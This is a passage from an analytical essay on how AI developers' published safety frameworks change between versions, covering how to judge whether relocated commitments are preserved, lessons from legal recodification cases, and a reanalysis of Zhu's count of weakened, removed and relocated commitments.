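The table can fairly list independent testing as "relocated" if it also records the lost detail. The duty to share findings with management should have its own row, marked as having no counterpart. Otherwise the one sentence about independent review will appear to preserve the whole audit provision.

### A missing text and an uncertain date

The passage Zhu matched comes from version 2 of the compliance document, dated July 24, 2026, five months after Anthropic dropped the audit provision from its policy. Zhu could not obtain any of the document's three earlier versions, so the match doesn't show that the passage existed when the policy changed.

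There is some indirect evidence that the December 2025 version already contained the passage on security testing in section 3. The changelog that Zhu reproduces from version 2 covers every revision since then. Its entries concern risk tiers, thresholds and terminology, and none mentions security testing. If the changelog is complete, the passage was probably in the document from the start. But changelogs often omit changes, and outsiders can't check this one against the missing texts. A saved copy of the December version could settle the question.

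If the passage does date from December, Anthropic had a detailed audit provision in its policy and a general one in its compliance document for about two months, then dropped the detailed one in February rather than transferring it. "Relocated" is still the right code under Zhu's definition, which depends only on where the commitment survives. But readers might take the word to mean that Anthropic moved the old promise into the compliance document, and the company's account of the rewrite doesn't connect the two texts.

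If Anthropic added the passage after February, the promise was absent from both documents for up to five months. The analyst should therefore record the date of the matched text in the correspondence table and note that its earlier wording is unknown.

### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's thresholds

Persuasion was one of the four risk categories in the Beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model was rated High if its content could be as persuasive as a skilled effort to change opinion across a country, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. As in the other categories, these levels limited what OpenAI could deploy and develop.

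In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its Preparedness Framework and began handling persuasion through its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. The Model Spec tells models not to help with the targeted manipulation of political views, and the company can ban customers who run influence campaigns. Neither rule specifies how persuasive a model may become before OpenAI has to withhold it.

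Whether the provision has a counterpart depends on the question the analyst assigned to it. The Model Spec and the usage rules contain a fairly full answer to "What does OpenAI do about persuasive misuse?" but none to "When will OpenAI hold back a model because it is too persuasive?" The second question fits the Beta better, because OpenAI built that framework around levels that restricted development and deployment. The threshold therefore had no counterpart in April 2025, even though OpenAI still had rules on persuasive misuse.

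OpenAI reasonably argues in its Frontier Governance Framework that many persuasion risks, including influence operations, are best addressed by measures such as monitoring after deployment, not by testing a model beforehand. A campaign's success depends on fake accounts, money and the audience as well as on how well a model writes, so a laboratory test of a single message could easily overstate or understate what a real campaign would achieve. Even in the Beta, OpenAI tested only the content of persuasive messages, not their distribution.

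Another possible reason is that persuasion may not meet Version 2's criteria for tracked categories. It is difficult to measure, and its harm may be neither instantaneous nor irremediable, since people can sometimes expose a campaign and undo part of the damage.

Critics objected that OpenAI was dropping the tests just as models were becoming more persuasive. Unlike testing, monitoring starts only after the company has decided to release a model, so it can't inform that decision. It also can't cover models that people run on their own computers, such as the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. And a campaign that swings an election may be impossible to undo, even if investigators expose it a month later.

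OpenAI's argument is a good reason to monitor persuasion but a weaker reason to drop the threshold. The company uses both monitoring and a threshold for cybersecurity, where the harm also depends on what attackers do with the model. The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a more serious reason to drop the threshold, since one that nobody can test reliably may not be worth much. Even so, OpenAI could have kept persuasion in the framework as a research category, as it did with nuclear and radiological threats.

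### Persuasion returns as harmful manipulation

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, thirteen months after it removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework. One of the new document's four risk categories is harmful manipulation, which OpenAI describes as "the strategic distortion of human behavior". The category includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

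| | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Model Spec and usage rules | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | How persuasive a model's content can be | What models and customers may do | Manipulation campaigns that use a model |
| Graded levels | Four | None | None |
| Main method | Tests before deployment | Model behaviour and enforcement | Monitoring after deployment |
| Reason to hold back a model | It is still High after safeguards | None | The remaining risk exceeds what OpenAI considers acceptable |

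The new category is a closer counterpart than the Model Spec, because it belongs to a system that can stop a deployment. But the new framework doesn't define the level of risk at which deployment would stop, as the Beta did. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three categories, and that its approach to manipulation is still in the early stages. Without an estimate for manipulation, it is hard to see how anyone could show that the remaining risk was unacceptable.

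OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because manipulation is a new area of systemic risk. That explains some caution, but not the lack of tiers. The company also calls most of its work on loss of control exploratory, yet it published three tiers for that category. It had published four levels for persuasion in 2023, so the area was not entirely new to OpenAI.

In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet understand persuasion well enough to include it in its commitments. According to the changelog of its compliance document, it introduced "nascent risk tiers" for harmful manipulation in March 2026, and it now lists manipulation among the risks that document covers. These tiers are an addition for Anthropic, whereas OpenAI uses the same category name for a risk that it used to track with thresholds and then dropped.

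The shared name probably comes from European regulation. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework drawn mainly from the EU's Code of Practice, and the framework has harmful manipulation as one of its four main categories. OpenAI says its document is meant to satisfy the Code. The category may have returned because the Code required it rather than because OpenAI reconsidered its 2025 decision. The reason matters for explaining the change but not for matching the provisions, since a new rule can cover the same issue as an old one whatever the company's reason for writing it.

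### How far to search

An analyst who searches only the new version of a policy may record a provision as removed when it has moved to another document. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has no thresholds for radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or cyber operations, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic doesn't explain why. They suggest that the company may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But the compliance document that Anthropic had published two months earlier covered all three, with tiers for assessing models, so Anthropic may have decided to deal with them there. The analyst would still need to compare the old provisions with the duties attached to those tiers before recording them as relocated.

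Searching too widely creates the opposite problem, false matches. Large developers publish hundreds of pages of policies, model reports and blog posts, and some vague sentence in them will resemble almost any old promise. For example, a statement that security controls are regularly tested could be matched to a dozen different security duties. Analysts therefore need a stricter test for a match as they search more documents.

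Zhu's collection includes nine versions of companion documents but leaves out the reports that developers publish with individual models, since those describe what a company did at one moment. Eight of the nine files are Anthropic's, including the three missing compliance texts, and the other is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The collection doesn't include OpenAI's Model Spec, so Zhu's procedure could not have recorded a provision as relocated there. Zhu found eight relocations in all, but the procedure was more likely to find them for Anthropic than for a developer with no companion documents in the collection.

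The search for a moved provision should start with every document the developer mentions when explaining the revision. OpenAI named the Model Spec when it removed persuasion, so an analyst has to read it, even if it turns out to contain no threshold. The search should also include any standing document that sets out how the developer manages the same risks, such as Anthropic's compliance framework, although the company's account of version 3.0 never linked that framework to the audits. Blog posts and reports on single models can help explain a change, but a commitment shouldn't count as moved to one of them unless the developer makes a continuing promise there.

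The analyst should fix the list of documents to search before tracing any provisions, using the same rule for every developer. Otherwise the analyst may search longer when a removal seems surprising than when it seems plausible. A table entry should name the documents searched, as in "no counterpart in version 2 or the Model Spec, as of April 15, 2025".

Some documents are not public. OpenAI calls its Frontier Governance Framework the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. The full text could contain more about manipulation, and may even predate the summary. An analyst can't count a provision that only the company and the regulator can read, but "no public counterpart" would be a more accurate label than "removed".

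### When a returning provision counts as new

Zhu accepted a text from five months after Anthropic's rewrite as evidence that provisions had moved, and noted the date. For OpenAI's version 2, Zhu did not consult the Frontier Governance Framework because it appeared thirteen months later. The different treatment is defensible because Anthropic's compliance document already existed when the company rewrote its policy, though perhaps with different wording, while OpenAI had published no such framework in April 2025. But Zhu sets no general limit on how much later a text can appear, and any fixed number of months would be arbitrary.

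The right treatment depends on what the analyst wants to know. To describe what OpenAI did in April 2025, the analyst should use only documents in force at the time. OpenAI removed the persuasion threshold then, regardless of what it published later. To find out whether the Beta's provision still stands, the analyst should compare it directly with every current document, including the Frontier Governance Framework. The same provision can therefore count as removed in the first comparison and have a counterpart in the second.

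The length of the gap still matters, but it is better judged by how often the duty comes due than by calendar time. Suppose a developer promises a security audit every December, deletes the promise in March and restores it in May. No audit comes due in between, so the gap probably has no practical effect. If the promise were instead to test every model before release, the developer could release several untested models in the same two months. OpenAI's persuasion threshold was this kind of per-release duty, and the company released GPT-5 and several later models while it was absent.

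Recording the dates avoids having to choose between "preserved" and "new".

| Period | OpenAI's public provisions on persuasion |
|---|---|
| December 18, 2023 to April 15, 2025 | Tracked category with four levels and limits on deployment and development |
| April 15, 2025 to May 28, 2026 | No threshold; rules for models and customers, and investigations of misuse |
| From May 28, 2026 | Those measures, and a risk category without tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework |

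Without the middle row, OpenAI would seem to have only renamed and loosened the category. The last row is also needed because it shows that OpenAI again treats manipulation as a risk that could, at least in principle, keep it from deploying a model.

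## When a moved provision counts as preserved

A table of dates shows when a provision was in force, but not whether the current version requires as much as the old one. Legislatures often replace laws, so courts have long had to decide whether a re-enacted provision continues the old law or creates a new one, and whether new wording changes the rule. Their answers rely on institutions that AI developers don't have, but some of the reasoning is useful for safety frameworks.

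### When a new law continues an old one

In August 1889 William Garland agreed to build part of a canal in Utah Territory for the Bear Lake company. Under an 1888 law, an unpaid builder could claim a lien, a right over the property until the owner pays, but had to sue within 90 days of filing the claim. In March 1890 the legislature repealed that law and enacted a similar one that allowed a year. Garland filed a claim for about $80,000 that December and sued more than 90 days but less than a year later.

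In *Bear Lake Irrigation Co. v. Garland* (1896), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a new lien law as a continuation of the old one with modifications, because both covered the same subject in similar terms and the new law took effect at the moment the old one ended. A company that held a mortgage on the canal had argued that Garland's suit was too late under the old law, and that under the new law the lien could date only from 1890 and would rank behind the October 1889 mortgage. The Court rejected this argument, so Garland's lien kept its earlier priority and Garland also got the longer deadline.

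A legal provision can therefore continue and change at the same time, and so can a provision in a safety framework. The Court's reasoning also depends on having no gap between the two laws. It wouldn't cover OpenAI's persuasion threshold, because thirteen months passed before the company published a related provision.

When a legislature reenacts a law, provisions that appear in both the old and new versions date from their first adoption, and omitted provisions lapse, under a rule in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2012), *Effect of reenactment on original statute*. In an 1871 case that Sullivan discusses in *A Textualist Response to Two Texts* (2025), the Supreme Court likewise held that courts can't keep omitted parts in force by interpretation.

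Section 17 of Britain's *Interpretation Act 1978* sets default rules for when Parliament repeals a provision and re-enacts it, "with or without modification". References to the old provision in other laws then count as references to the new one, and regulations made under the old provision stay valid if ministers could have made them under the new one. The rules don't apply if Parliament shows a contrary intention, and Parliament has excluded them from many Acts, including the Sentencing Act 2020. They keep the legal system working during a replacement, but don't settle whether the new provision means the same as the old.

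### Does new wording mean a new rule?

American courts apply a presumption to this question, at least when Congress is only reorganising the law. *Fourco Glass Co. v. Transmirra Products Corp.* (1957) concerned where a patent owner could sue a company. The old law allowed a suit in a district where the defendant was an "inhabitant", or where it had both infringed the patent and kept a regular place of business. When Congress recodified the law in 1948, the revisers split this section in two and replaced "inhabitant" with "resides". Another section of the new code treated a corporation as resident wherever it did business. If that definition applied to patent cases, the patent owner could sue Fourco in New York, where it did business but nobody had shown infringement.

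The Supreme Court held that the rule had not changed. It said that dividing parts of one section between two didn't alter the rule's scope, and that courts should not infer a change of policy from a recodification unless Congress had clearly expressed one. The committees behind the bill had stated that the revisers' notes explained every change to the text, and the notes for this section described "inhabitant" and "resident" as synonyms. Justice Harlan dissented, partly because he thought the Court had given the notes too much weight.

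The Court applied the same presumption in *Finley v. United States* (1989). A woman suing the federal government over a plane crash that killed her husband and two children wanted to add a city and a power company to the case. The 1948 revisers had changed "any claim against the United States" to "civil actions on claims against the United States", and she argued that a "civil action" could include other defendants. The Court concluded instead that the revisers had inserted "civil action" throughout the provisions on the district courts' jurisdiction because recent court rules had made it the standard term.

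Ordinary amendments, by contrast, are presumed to change meaning. Scalia and Garner write in *Reading Law* (2012) that a significant change in language suggests a change in meaning unless the legislature was consolidating or restyling the law. In *Stone v. Immigration and Naturalization Service* (1995), the Supreme Court similarly presumed that Congress intends its amendments to have a real and substantial effect, and rejected a reading under which an amendment would hardly ever have mattered.

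Even for recodified laws, lower courts disagree about whether to follow the old text or the new one. Sullivan finds that some side with the original wording and others refuse to look at it. She proposes that courts follow the new text where it is clear and, where it is ambiguous or silent, avoid any reading that contradicts the original. Her main example is the federal law that lets people sue officials for violating their rights. The original text of 1871 specifically ruled out what courts now call qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials from many such suits. The codified text doesn't mention the defence, and since 1967 the Supreme Court has read the law as allowing it. If Sullivan is right, a revision that wasn't supposed to change the law hid an important rule for decades.

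### Can analysts borrow the presumption?

An analyst might want to treat a reorganised safety framework as the Supreme Court treated the 1948 code. The argument has three premises:

1. A developer that reorganises its framework is doing much the same job as a legislature that recodifies a law.
2. People who restate existing duties usually mean to keep them, and say so when they don't.
3. When new wording is unclear, readers should go by what its writers probably meant.

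If all three are true, readers should treat a restated commitment as unchanged unless the developer clearly announces a change.

The comparison with recodification is weak because recodification is a separate job with a limited mandate. Congress requires the office that prepares the United States Code to keep to the policy of the original laws. When Congress restated its laws on *Money and Finance* in the Code in 1982, it added that the new sections "may not be construed as making a substantive change in the laws replaced." Rhode Island's law revision office can restate whole titles of state law, but *Enactment of supplemental reenactments by the law revision director*, in the Rhode Island General Laws, requires it to bring any substantive changes to the legislature in a separate bill.

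Anthropic and OpenAI have no such clause in their frameworks, and they mix editorial changes with changes of policy. In version 3.3 of its policy, Anthropic revised a weapons threshold and made minor changes to terminology. It called version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite", which doesn't imply that the old duties were only restated. Under Scalia and Garner's rule, a revision like that counts as an ordinary amendment, so its new wording suggests new meaning.

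How often developers keep the duties they restate depends on the revision. Zhu coded nearly all the commitments in Anthropic's policy as unchanged between versions 3.0 and 3.1, so a reader who presumed continuity would have been right about most of them. In the rewrite from version 2.2 to 3.0, only 9 of 69 commitments had no material change by Zhu's counts, so the same reader would have been wrong about the other 60.

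Readers can't rely on developers to announce the exceptions either. In *Fourco*, the Supreme Court could treat the revisers' silence as evidence because their notes covered every change. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 is much less complete. Zhu found that it did not identify 27 of the 86 material changes in that revision, including new commitments, even in general terms.

The premise about what the writers probably meant has a different problem, because a developer writes, interprets and amends its own framework. In law, separate bodies draft, enact and interpret a text, and the presumption protects the legislature's policy from drafters who have no authority to change it. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the company's policy, but the board is part of the company and doesn't publish rulings on disputed wording.

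In 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy had specified for testing how well a model could act on its own. In its review of its first year under the policy, the company acknowledged that the old text "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update", which it had not made. It judged the new tests better, concluded that the lapse posed minimal risk, and removed the ambiguity when it wrote version 2.0. Nobody outside the company had the power to decide what the old wording required, although Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the lapse and its judgement may well have been right.

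The presumption also has a different effect when no court can enforce the text. Garland won a place ahead of the mortgage because judges could enforce the continued law. If an analyst presumes that a developer's old promise continues, the developer gets credit for the promise but doesn't have to keep it. This objection is weaker for documents that developers publish under California's SB 53, since a court may have to interpret them.

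The case for borrowing the presumption is stronger if it serves as a demand on the developer. Readers could announce that they will hold a company to its old commitment until the company clearly says it has dropped it. This would give developers a reason to list their changes, and it works best with Sullivan's approach to unclear wording. For example, readers could reasonably expect Anthropic's "ASL-3 protections", which it no longer defines in full, to be as strong as the standard in version 2.2. But they should raise that expectation as a question to the company, and the correspondence table should mark the point as unresolved until the company answers.

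The rule from *Bear Lake* is easier to apply to AI safety frameworks. Analysts can treat a replaced provision as continuing in modified form without assuming how much it has changed.

### When a developer calls an edit a clarification

Developers could reply that this is too suspicious. They describe many of their edits as clarifications, and some clearly are. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. It had always been free to do so, so the new sentence didn't change its duties. If critics treated every edit as a retreat, a cautious company might leave confusing or outdated text alone. *How to Change Laws Without Changing the Law* (Geddes, 2020) discusses a similar difficulty that lawmakers face with plain-language reform.

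That is a good argument against presuming that every change of wording changes the substance, but it doesn't justify presuming that the substance is unchanged. An analyst can compare the two texts without either presumption. If the developer calls a change a "clarification", that is evidence of what it meant, but the change may still affect what outsiders can hold it to.

The other clarification in version 3.1 did exactly that. Anthropic explained that readers could have taken its phrase about doubling the rate of progress to mean either twice as much overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers who were twice as productive, and said it had always meant overall progress. Suppose a model doubled researchers' output, but a shortage of computing power kept progress well below double. Before the revision, an outsider could have argued that the model met the threshold. The revision ruled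 out that argument, even if Anthropic had never accepted it.

*Finley* suggests a check for harmless edits. The revisers in that case used the new term across the code, for a reason unrelated to who could sue whom. If a developer replaces "employees" with "staff" everywhere, consistent style explains the edit. Style is a poor explanation if the developer replaces "will" with "aims to" in one promise but leaves "will" in the promises around it.

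### Six conditions for a preserved commitment

A commitment is preserved if its counterpart in the later version meets six conditions. The same actor must be responsible. The trigger and scope must cover at least the same models, risks and occasions. The duty must require at least as much, and the developer must promise it at least as firmly. Failure to meet the duty must have the same consequence, such as a halt to deployment. The commitment must be at least as well protected against later change. A new section number, a different tier name or a sentence shared with another commitment makes no difference unless it affects one of these conditions.

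The list resembles Zhu's list for identifying material changes, which covers scope, trigger, actor, strength of obligation, disclosure and consequence. Here disclosure is part of the duty, because publishing a report or sending it to a regulator is something the developer has to do. Zhu's list has no separate entry for protection against later change. That protection belongs in a test for moved provisions because moving a provision can change how well it is protected, even if its wording stays the same.

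A commitment that fails a condition counts as deleted if nothing in the documents searched still commits the developer to any part of it, and as weakened otherwise. Every removal is therefore a deletion. A commitment that survives only as advice to the industry is also deleted, although the advice is still its counterpart and belongs in the correspondence table.

| Condition | Weakened if | Deleted if |
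|---|---|---|
| Actor | A vaguer or less accountable part of the company has to act | Nobody in the company has to act |
| Trigger and scope | The duty covers fewer models, risks or occasions | It covers none of the old ones |
| Duty | The company has to do less, or may do it later | The company has to do nothing that answers the old question |
| Force | "Will" becomes "aims to" or "may" | The text only gives advice |
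| Consequence | Failure no longer leads to a stated response | Never for this reason alone |
| Protection against later change | The company can drop the commitment more easily | Never for this reason alone |

Suppose a framework contains this promise: "The company will get the board's approval before it releases a Tier 2 model, and will withdraw any model released without it." If the company keeps the first half and cuts the second, the promise is weakened, because releasing a model without approval no longer has a stated consequence. The board still has to approve each release, so the promise isn't deleted. If the new text is "Developers should seek their boards' approval", the promise is deleted, because the company no longer has to do anything.

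If the developer moves the whole promise, word for word, into a manual that its safety team can edit without asking anyone, the promise is weakened. The company's duty is the same for now, but a promise that the safety team can cancel binds the company less than one that only the board can cancel. The table should record that protection was the only condition to fail. If a developer instead loosens the rule for amending its entire framework, the analyst should record that once for the document, because marking every commitment as weakened would make the other changes hard to find.

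Some counterparts fail one condition and improve on another. Zhu codes a commitment that is weaker in one respect and stronger in another as weakened, and flags it as mixed. This rule is sensible when each commitment needs a single code, since there is no obvious way to weigh a lost deadline against a wider scope. A table with the six conditions can show both changes.

A commitment can fail this test over a fairly small change, which may seem too strict. Replacing a committee with a more vaguely named one and cutting a safety test from every release to every third release would both count as weakenings. Stating which condition failed and by how much distinguishes minor weakenings from major ones. Ignoring small failures would be worse, since a developer could then weaken a commitment slightly in each revision without any weakening being recorded.

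### Whether readers can find the provision

None of the six conditions concerns how easy the provision is to find. Suppose a developer moves a promise to page 90 of another document and tells nobody. Its staff still have to keep the promise, and a regulator who finds it can still ask whether they did. Poor signposting is a fault, but the developer can fix it by adding a sentence that gives the promise's new location, whereas fixing a weakened promise requires strengthening the promise itself.

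If analysts combined the two questions, a developer that openly announced the end of a commitment would also score better than one that quietly deleted it, although neither commitment survives. Openness deserves credit, but it should be recorded separately. Zhu also separates the two, using one set of codes for what happened to a commitment and another for whether the developer's account identified the change.

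Zhu's results show that changes that are hard to find often don't weaken a commitment. Developers' accounts failed to fully identify six of the eight relocations and 28 of 54 changes that made a commitment stronger. An analyst who treated incomplete disclosure as a sign of weakening would have misjudged all 28 of the strengthening changes.

The best objection to counting a hard-to-find provision as preserved is that public commitments are meant partly for outsiders. Companies keep promises partly because someone might catch them breaking one, and nobody can check a promise they don't know about. This is a strong reason to report findability beside every verdict. But a patient reader can still find a badly signposted promise, so poor findability alone shouldn't change the verdict. The verdict should change only if the developer withdraws the text from public view, because the promise is then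 no longer a public commitment.

### The test on four provisions

| Provision | Conditions that fail | Verdict | Where a reader finds it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure move: Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement agreements | None | Preserved | Another section of the same policy |
| Merger: Google DeepMind's three review councils | Actor | Weakened | The same framework, as an "appropriate governance function" |
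| Relocation to recommendations: Anthropic's ASL-4 security for models that dramatically speed up AI research | Actor, duty, force, consequence | Fixed requirement deleted; a conditional duty remains | The industry column of the same policy |
| Relocation to a companion document: Anthropic's security audits | Actor, duty, consequence | Independent testing weakened; reporting to management deleted | A compliance document that Anthropic's account of the revision doesn't connect to the audits |

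Google DeepMind could restore its "preserved" verdict by naming its councils again. Anthropic's security requirement is harder to sum up because the part most readers would look for is gone, but the promise of security research and the duty to delay when clearly ahead remain. The requirement as a whole is therefore weakened rather than removed.

The audits may have gained protection, because the compliance framework has legal backing. This gain doesn't cancel the losses, but it does mean that moving the provision to another document didn't cause the weakening. If Anthropic had copied the old audit provision into the compliance document in full, the result might have been stronger than the original.

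### Is relocation itself a loss?

Some analysts would count every relocation as a loss. Zhu counts relocated provisions along with weakened and removed ones when calculating how often developers weaken their commitments. There are good reasons for this. A developer's main framework is the document its board approves and outsiders read, so a provision that leaves it usually loses some protection, and often loses its link to the thresholds that gave it effect. The rule is also simple, and a developer can't get around it by pointing to a vague sentence elsewhere.

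But it gives the wrong answer when a provision moves to a more binding document. Suppose a developer promises in a voluntary policy to report serious incidents within 15 days, then moves that promise, word for word, to a document that the law requires it to follow. The duty is no weaker, and the developer now has a legal reason to fulfill it.

A provision can lose standing when it moves, even if its words survive. The British rule on re-enactment, under which references follow a provision to its new Act, works because both Acts are law. A recommendation doesn't have the same standing as a commitment, so the comparison fails for Anthropic's security requirement.

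Even in law, a provision can lose its effect when it is moved. Sullivan describes a federal case from 2000 in which the revisers had put a provision in a note instead of the main text of the code. The court refused to consider the provision even though its words had survived. Other courts might have decided differently.

A third approach treats "relocated" as a separate outcome from "lost" and "preserved". Zhu does this when coding individual commitments, before grouping the results. This avoids a hasty verdict and lets readers know they need to look elsewhere for the provision. But the label gives a provision's location without describing what it requires. The same label would cover the security requirement that Anthropic now only recommends, the audits that it describes in less detail, and the incident report that became legally binding.

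It is better to record the relocation in one column and use the six conditions for the verdict. A relocated provision can then be marked preserved, strengthened, weakened or deleted, like any other. "Relocated" should appear without a verdict only when the analyst can't apply the conditions, for example because the developer has withdrawn the text that was in force at the time. The audit verdict in the table is based on the July 2026 text of Anthropic's compliance framework, so the accurate entry for the five months before that is "relocated, strength unknown".

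## How much the matching rule changes the measured result

A wrong match misleads readers about one commitment. If an analyst adds up hundreds of verdicts to measure how often developers weaken their promises, wrong matches could also distort the total. Zhu published such a total in September 2026, with enough detail to calculate how much other matching decisions would change it.

### The count and its rules

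Zhu collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version label. For the main results, Zhu traced 12 of the 19 version pairs. The other seven were the five pairs with a redline (Zhu traced one of these separately) and one more pair each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The coding sheet has 710 rows. Zhu calls each one a commitment instance, because a commitment gets a new row every time its developer revises the framework. 536 of the rows are commitments in the earlier version of a pair of framework versions, and nearly all the others are additions.

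Zhu requires a counterpart to govern the same category and the same object, where "category" means a type of commitment, such as disclosure or security, not a kind of risk. Zhu codes a commitment with a counterpart as retained, strengthened or weakened. A commitment without one counts as removed, or as relocated if it survives in a companion document or in the framework's own recommendations. A later commitment with no counterpart in the earlier version counts as added.

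Under Zhu's rule for lists, dropping an item from a list that starts with "including" is a material change because it narrows the commitment, while dropping one from a list that starts with "for example" is not, because the item was only an illustration. By that rule, deleting "e.g. 2x" from Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research would not be material, but Zhu codes the new threshold as weakened because it lost a quantitative anchor. A clearer reason is that the old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and the new one covers only a model that "has been used" that way.

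The table gives the results for each revision.

| Revision | Earlier commitments | Changed materially | Weakened, removed or relocated | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 57 | 47 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 60 | 56 | 26 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 41 | 32 | 30 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 23 | 17 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
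| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 24 | 11 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 40 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| xAI, February 10 to 20, 2025 | 42 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 42 | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 34 | 24 | 10 |
| **Total** | **536** | **306** | **230** | **173** |

Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 (75%) of the 306 earlier commitments that changed materially. The share stays between 67% and 78% when Zhu leaves out any one developer.

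Of all 536 earlier commitments, 43% got weaker, disappeared or left the framework's commitments, 43% stayed the same, and 14% became stronger. The 75% is higher because it covers only the 306 commitments that changed and leaves out the 230 that didn't, so it doesn't mean that developers weaken three-quarters of their commitments when they revise a framework.

Only eight of the 230 losses are relocations. Without them, the share is 222 of 298, still about 75%. Even if Zhu had counted all eight as strengthened, the share would be 222 of 306, or 73%. Whether relocation is a loss in itself therefore hardly affects this total, though it matters a great deal for Anthropic's security audits.

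Zhu's other main measure is how many changes developers fail to identify in their own accounts. The eight pairs that came with an account contain 392 material changes. Under the strict standard, a reader of the account must be able to tell that the commitment changed and in which direction. Developers failed to identify 252 changes (64%) by this standard, including six of the eight relocations. The lenient standard also accepts an account that names only the commitment or its class, which reduces the number to 118 (30%).

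Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings, removals and relocations, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the rates were 33% and 30%, so the gap comes mostly from developers mentioning a subject without saying in which direction it changed.

### Three removals that became weakenings

A Claude model did the first coding. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, which changed only four outcomes, and accepted the other 466 after checking 45 of them.

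Far more outcomes changed after the three repeat runs, in which the model could not see the earlier codes. On 249 rows, at least one of these runs disagreed with Zhu's codes. Zhu re-examined all of these rows, had fresh copies of the model code them again, and reviewed the remaining disagreements. Together these steps changed 43 outcomes.

Only some of the 43 were disputes about matching. Zhu also changed 19 judgements about whether a change was material. A retained commitment by definition has no material change, so those 19 would account for moves into or out of "retained". The other 24 or so would be choices between outcomes such as removed and weakened. In the three cases below, Zhu first found no counterpart and later accepted one.

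| Earlier commitment | Counterpart accepted later | Repeat runs that found it | Did the developer's account identify the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: assess a model fully after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months | Two of three | First coded no, then partly |
| OpenAI: continue to enable outside research and government access | A discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | All three | No, in both codings |
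| Naver, a South Korean internet company: aim to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | An impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards | Two of three | Yes, in both codings |

Zhu had read the OpenAI row individually, agreed that OpenAI had removed the commitment, and picked it as a headline example. Zhu had also individually approved the Naver row. A reviewer can check a proposed match by comparing two passages, but has to search the whole later document to confirm that no match exists. Reviewers can therefore easily miss the error when a first pass wrongly reports "none", and a count based on one pass probably contains too many removals.

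The new pairings are reasonable but not certain. OpenAI's old promise was meant to deepen the testing of its models, and the new clause on outside evaluation still deals with that. But the new clause offers less than "weakened" might suggest to a researcher who wanted access for some other purpose, or to a government that wanted any access. Naver's old and new texts both specify when the company evaluates its systems, so that match is easier to defend.

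None of the three corrections changed the figure of 230, because Zhu counts removed and weakened commitments together. But they matter to anyone who quotes a single row. Until the repeat runs, for example, Zhu classed OpenAI's commitment to outside access as removed, which was probably incorrect.

The new match also changed the disclosure verdict in Anthropic's row. Once Zhu accepted the Risk Report schedule as a match for the trigger, Anthropic's announcement of that schedule counted as a partial account of the change.

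### What a missed match does to the totals

Suppose an old framework contains "The company will test every new model" and the new one contains "The company may test new models". An analyst who matches these sentences records one weakening, while one who misses the match records a removal and an addition, so one material change is counted as two. Either way, one old commitment counts as having got worse, so the 75% depends less on the matching rule than the total number of changes does.

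The share can change if the overlooked successor is at least as strong as the old commitment. Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, including 26 additions. Suppose five of those additions really succeeded five commitments coded as removed.

| What the five additions really were | Material changes | Additions | Earlier commitments changed | Weakened, removed or relocated | Share |
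|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New commitments, as coded | 86 | 26 | 60 | 56 | 93% |
| Weaker successors | 81 | 21 | 60 | 56 | 93% |
| Equally strong successors | 76 | 21 | 55 | 51 | 93% |
| Stronger successors | 81 | 21 | 60 | 51 | 85% |

If the successors were equally strong, Anthropic would have kept five commitments that the count includes as losses. The share would still round to 93%, because a retained commitment drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. The error would be visible only when losses are measured against all 69 earlier commitments, where they would fall from 81% to 74%.

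Five errors in one revision barely affect the pooled result. If all five successors were stronger, 225 of 306 changes to existing commitments, or 74%, would still loosen them. A harsher test is to assume that all 31 removals Zhu records in the eight pairs with a developer's account were missed matches. If all 31 commitments had stronger successors, and xAI's rows stayed as they are, the share would be 199 of 306, or 65%. If all 31 had equally strong successors, it would be 199 of 275, or 72%. Missed matches alone would not overturn the finding that most changes loosen existing commitments.

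The disclosure rate could rise or fall. Under the strict standard, Anthropic's account of version 3.0 left 58 of the 86 changes unidentified, or 67%. If the account had identified the five additions but neither the five removals nor the five weakenings that should replace these ten changes, the corrected unidentified share would be 58 of 81, or 72%. If it had identified none of these additions, removals or weakenings, the share would be 53 of 81, or 65%.

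An analyst can also match too freely. Pairing a removed promise with a new one on a different subject hides both the removal and the addition. If the new promise is firmer, the analyst also counts a strengthening that never happened. The risk is greatest in a revision like Meta's, where any promise that seems to be missing has many plausible matches among the 57 new commitments.

For Naver, Zhu compared the 2026 framework with an English summary page of the 2024 one, and warns that this overcounts additions. A promise that Naver made in 2024 but left out of the summary would look new in 2026, and no matching rule can correct for that.

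### How the texts are divided

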